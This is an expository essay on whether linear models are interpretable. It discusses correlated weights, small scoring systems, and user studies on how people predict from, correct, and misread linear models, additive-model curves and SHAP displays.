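A linear model's weights can fail every test for being separately understandable and still be easier for people to work with than the inside of a neural network. Molnar tentatively takes this view in *Scope of Interpretability*. He gives no argument for it, but one is that the weight on rooms takes only a sentence or two to explain, as a description of surplus rooms. A weight inside a network connects two internal quantities that may not have names, and it can often be rescaled without changing any prediction. This is a weak comparison, though, because researchers rarely try to explain an ordinary network one weight at a time.

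Lipton compares whole models, and on that comparison a linear model with thousands of weights can lose to a compact network. He also thinks deep networks have an advantage when people want explanations after the fact, because researchers can visualize or cluster what a network has learned. On the other hand, he grants that linear models seem to have a better track record in studying the natural world, though he knows of no theoretical reason for this. He concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense. (Human decision-makers, he notes, are not transparent in any of his senses.)

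According to *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023), linear models can be interpretable when all the features measure the same property, such as temperature at different times. It considers this claim harder to defend for mixed features, which are typical in healthcare, and warns that the weights of heavily correlated features can mislead in either case. That warning applies to many models whose features all measure the same property, because such features are often strongly correlated. Temperatures an hour apart are one example, and the averages over neighbouring distances in the glass data are another.

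### Models small enough to grasp whole

If the parts are hard to understand separately, one option is to make the model small enough to understand as a whole. Kaur, Nori and colleagues note in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against explaining black-box models after the fact in high-stakes decisions, because the explanations may not match what the models do. She and Berk Ustun have developed scoring systems for medicine and criminal justice. These are linear models with few features and small whole-number weights, so people can add up the points by hand.

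The house model can become a scoring system with almost no loss of accuracy. Each house gets 3 points per unit of size and loses 1 point per unit of rooms. Multiplying the points by 0.378 predicts the price with an R² of 0.658, compared with 0.659 for the exact weights. The minus sign on rooms still needs the same explanation, but a reader has to keep only one correlation in mind to understand it. Eight features have 28 pairwise correlations, and a hundred have 4,950.

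Making a model small doesn't separate its parts, but it makes it feasible to understand them together. The small model may still be only one of many good ones, as each of Breiman's three five-feature equations was.

### Guessing what a model will predict

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people benefit from a small linear model with visible weights. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, nearly all of them with a model's help. Some had a model with two features:

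price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Other participants had a model with eight features, including bedrooms, total rooms and distance from the subway. The researchers showed the weights to some participants and hid them from the rest. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

Both models accounted for 82% of the variance in prices. To keep their predictions similar, the researchers gave both the same intercept and the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, and fitted only the other six weights. They picked ordinary apartments for which the two predictions agreed when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

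In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. A fifth group had no model. The averages for the ten ordinary apartments were:

| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate |
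|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw two weights were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions, and those who saw eight were the worst. Even with two weights, people missed by about 11% of the model's average prediction, so many of them probably estimated the answer instead of calculating it. Still, the result supports using linear models with few weights when people have to apply a rule by hand.

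People who could see the weights of the small model did not follow it significantly more closely than others followed the large hidden one, though the researchers had expected them to. Following the model more closely would have helped, because its average error was about $180,000 and every group with a model did worse than that. These groups still did much better than the people who had no model.

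### Catching a bad prediction

Visible weights might also help people notice when a model is wrong. To test this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model predicted a price of about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than for the same apartment with one bathroom.

People who saw the two weights priced this apartment at $1.48 million on average, almost the same as the model's price. The other three groups that had a model averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. Overall, people who saw weights corrected the model less than people who did not.

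The results were less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. The four groups stayed about equally close to the model's prediction, but those who saw weights made larger errors in estimating the actual price, and people without a model made the smallest.

A second experiment, with all prices divided by ten, gave similar results. In a third, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw a model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse than those who didn't. In the fourth, some participants got a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less, but with the warning there was no significant difference between the groups.

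The researchers suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's strange layout. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a possibility the researchers raised before the first experiment, that people may follow a model more if they understand how it reaches its predictions. A warning could help in either case.

The researchers could set this trap because they could read the weights. They saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms when everything else stayed the same, and they write that a black box would have been harder to analyse this way. This is a good argument for linear models, because an expert can correctly tell from a single weight how the formula behaves for strange inputs, even if the features are correlated.

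They also point out that policymakers may demand a transparent model to ensure that judges' decisions do not depend on race or proxies for it. A list of weights can show that race is not a feature, but it cannot show whether another feature is a proxy for race.

### How data scientists read curves and Shapley values

Most of the participants in the apartment experiments were probably not used to reading models, so professionals might do better. Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Six used an additive model and its curves, and five used boosted trees with SHAP, which displays Shapley values.

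The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, two features contained the same information about education, so the model could split the importance between them and make each look less important than education really was. Only three of the 11 participants noticed, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The researchers had also replaced some high earners' ages with the average, 38, which made predicted income spike at that age. Four participants noticed. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

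On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues the researchers were looking for, yet rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7. Eleven people are too few for precise estimates, but the study shows that even professionals can overlook a duplicated feature.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning, asking what the scores in the displays represented. Only 5.6% accurately described the scores in displays that explained a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so for plots of a single feature. About half did not understand the displays at all, and often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers.

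People did better at reading facts off the charts, such as which feature was the third most important. On these questions, people who used the additive model were more accurate than those who used SHAP. They also felt more confident and found the task less demanding. This suggests that separate curves are easier to read than Shapley values, though the two groups also saw different models. It does not show that people understood what the curves meant.

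For about half of the survey participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but few participants in any group expressed suspicion about it. On average, participants thought the model was ready for use.

### Doing the sum and knowing what a weight means

Neither study compared a linear model with a neural network, so they can't settle the disagreement between Molnar and Lipton. They also provide little evidence about how people interpret correlated weights. Guessing a model's prediction mainly takes arithmetic, which someone can do perfectly without knowing why a weight is negative.

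The apartment study did contain a suitable example. Its eight-feature model gave total rooms a negative weight because that feature was correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought this might have confused people or made them think the model was wrong, but they did not test it. The study also removed one of the main difficulties by using the same bathroom weight in both models, since adding bedrooms and total rooms would normally change that weight.

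*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) describes an experiment on how people perceive weights and act on them. Participants see the weights an algorithm gives to a résumé and a cover letter, and in some versions also to an interview and a LinkedIn profile, then decide how many hours to spend improving each. This requires more than arithmetic, because they have to work out where their effort is worth most. But they choose the hours for each feature separately, so it is realistic to assume that one feature changes while the others stay the same, unlike with size and rooms.

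*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* uses mathematics and refitted models to argue that multicollinearity can make weights "difficult or even impossible" to interpret, but it does not test this with readers. None of these studies measures how often people misread the weight of a correlated feature.

It would be simple to test this with the house model. Researchers could show people the two weights and the correlations, and ask them three questions:

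1. What does the model predict for a house one standard deviation above average in both size and rooms? (0.768)
2. Do houses with more rooms sell for less in these data? (No, they sell for more.)
3. Would an owner raise the price of her house by knocking down a wall between two rooms? (The weights alone cannot tell us.)

The first question tests the skill that the apartment experiments measured. The minus sign on rooms doesn't make that question harder, but it could easily lead someone to answer yes to the other two. Repeating the test with uncorrelated features would show how many of the mistakes are due to correlation.
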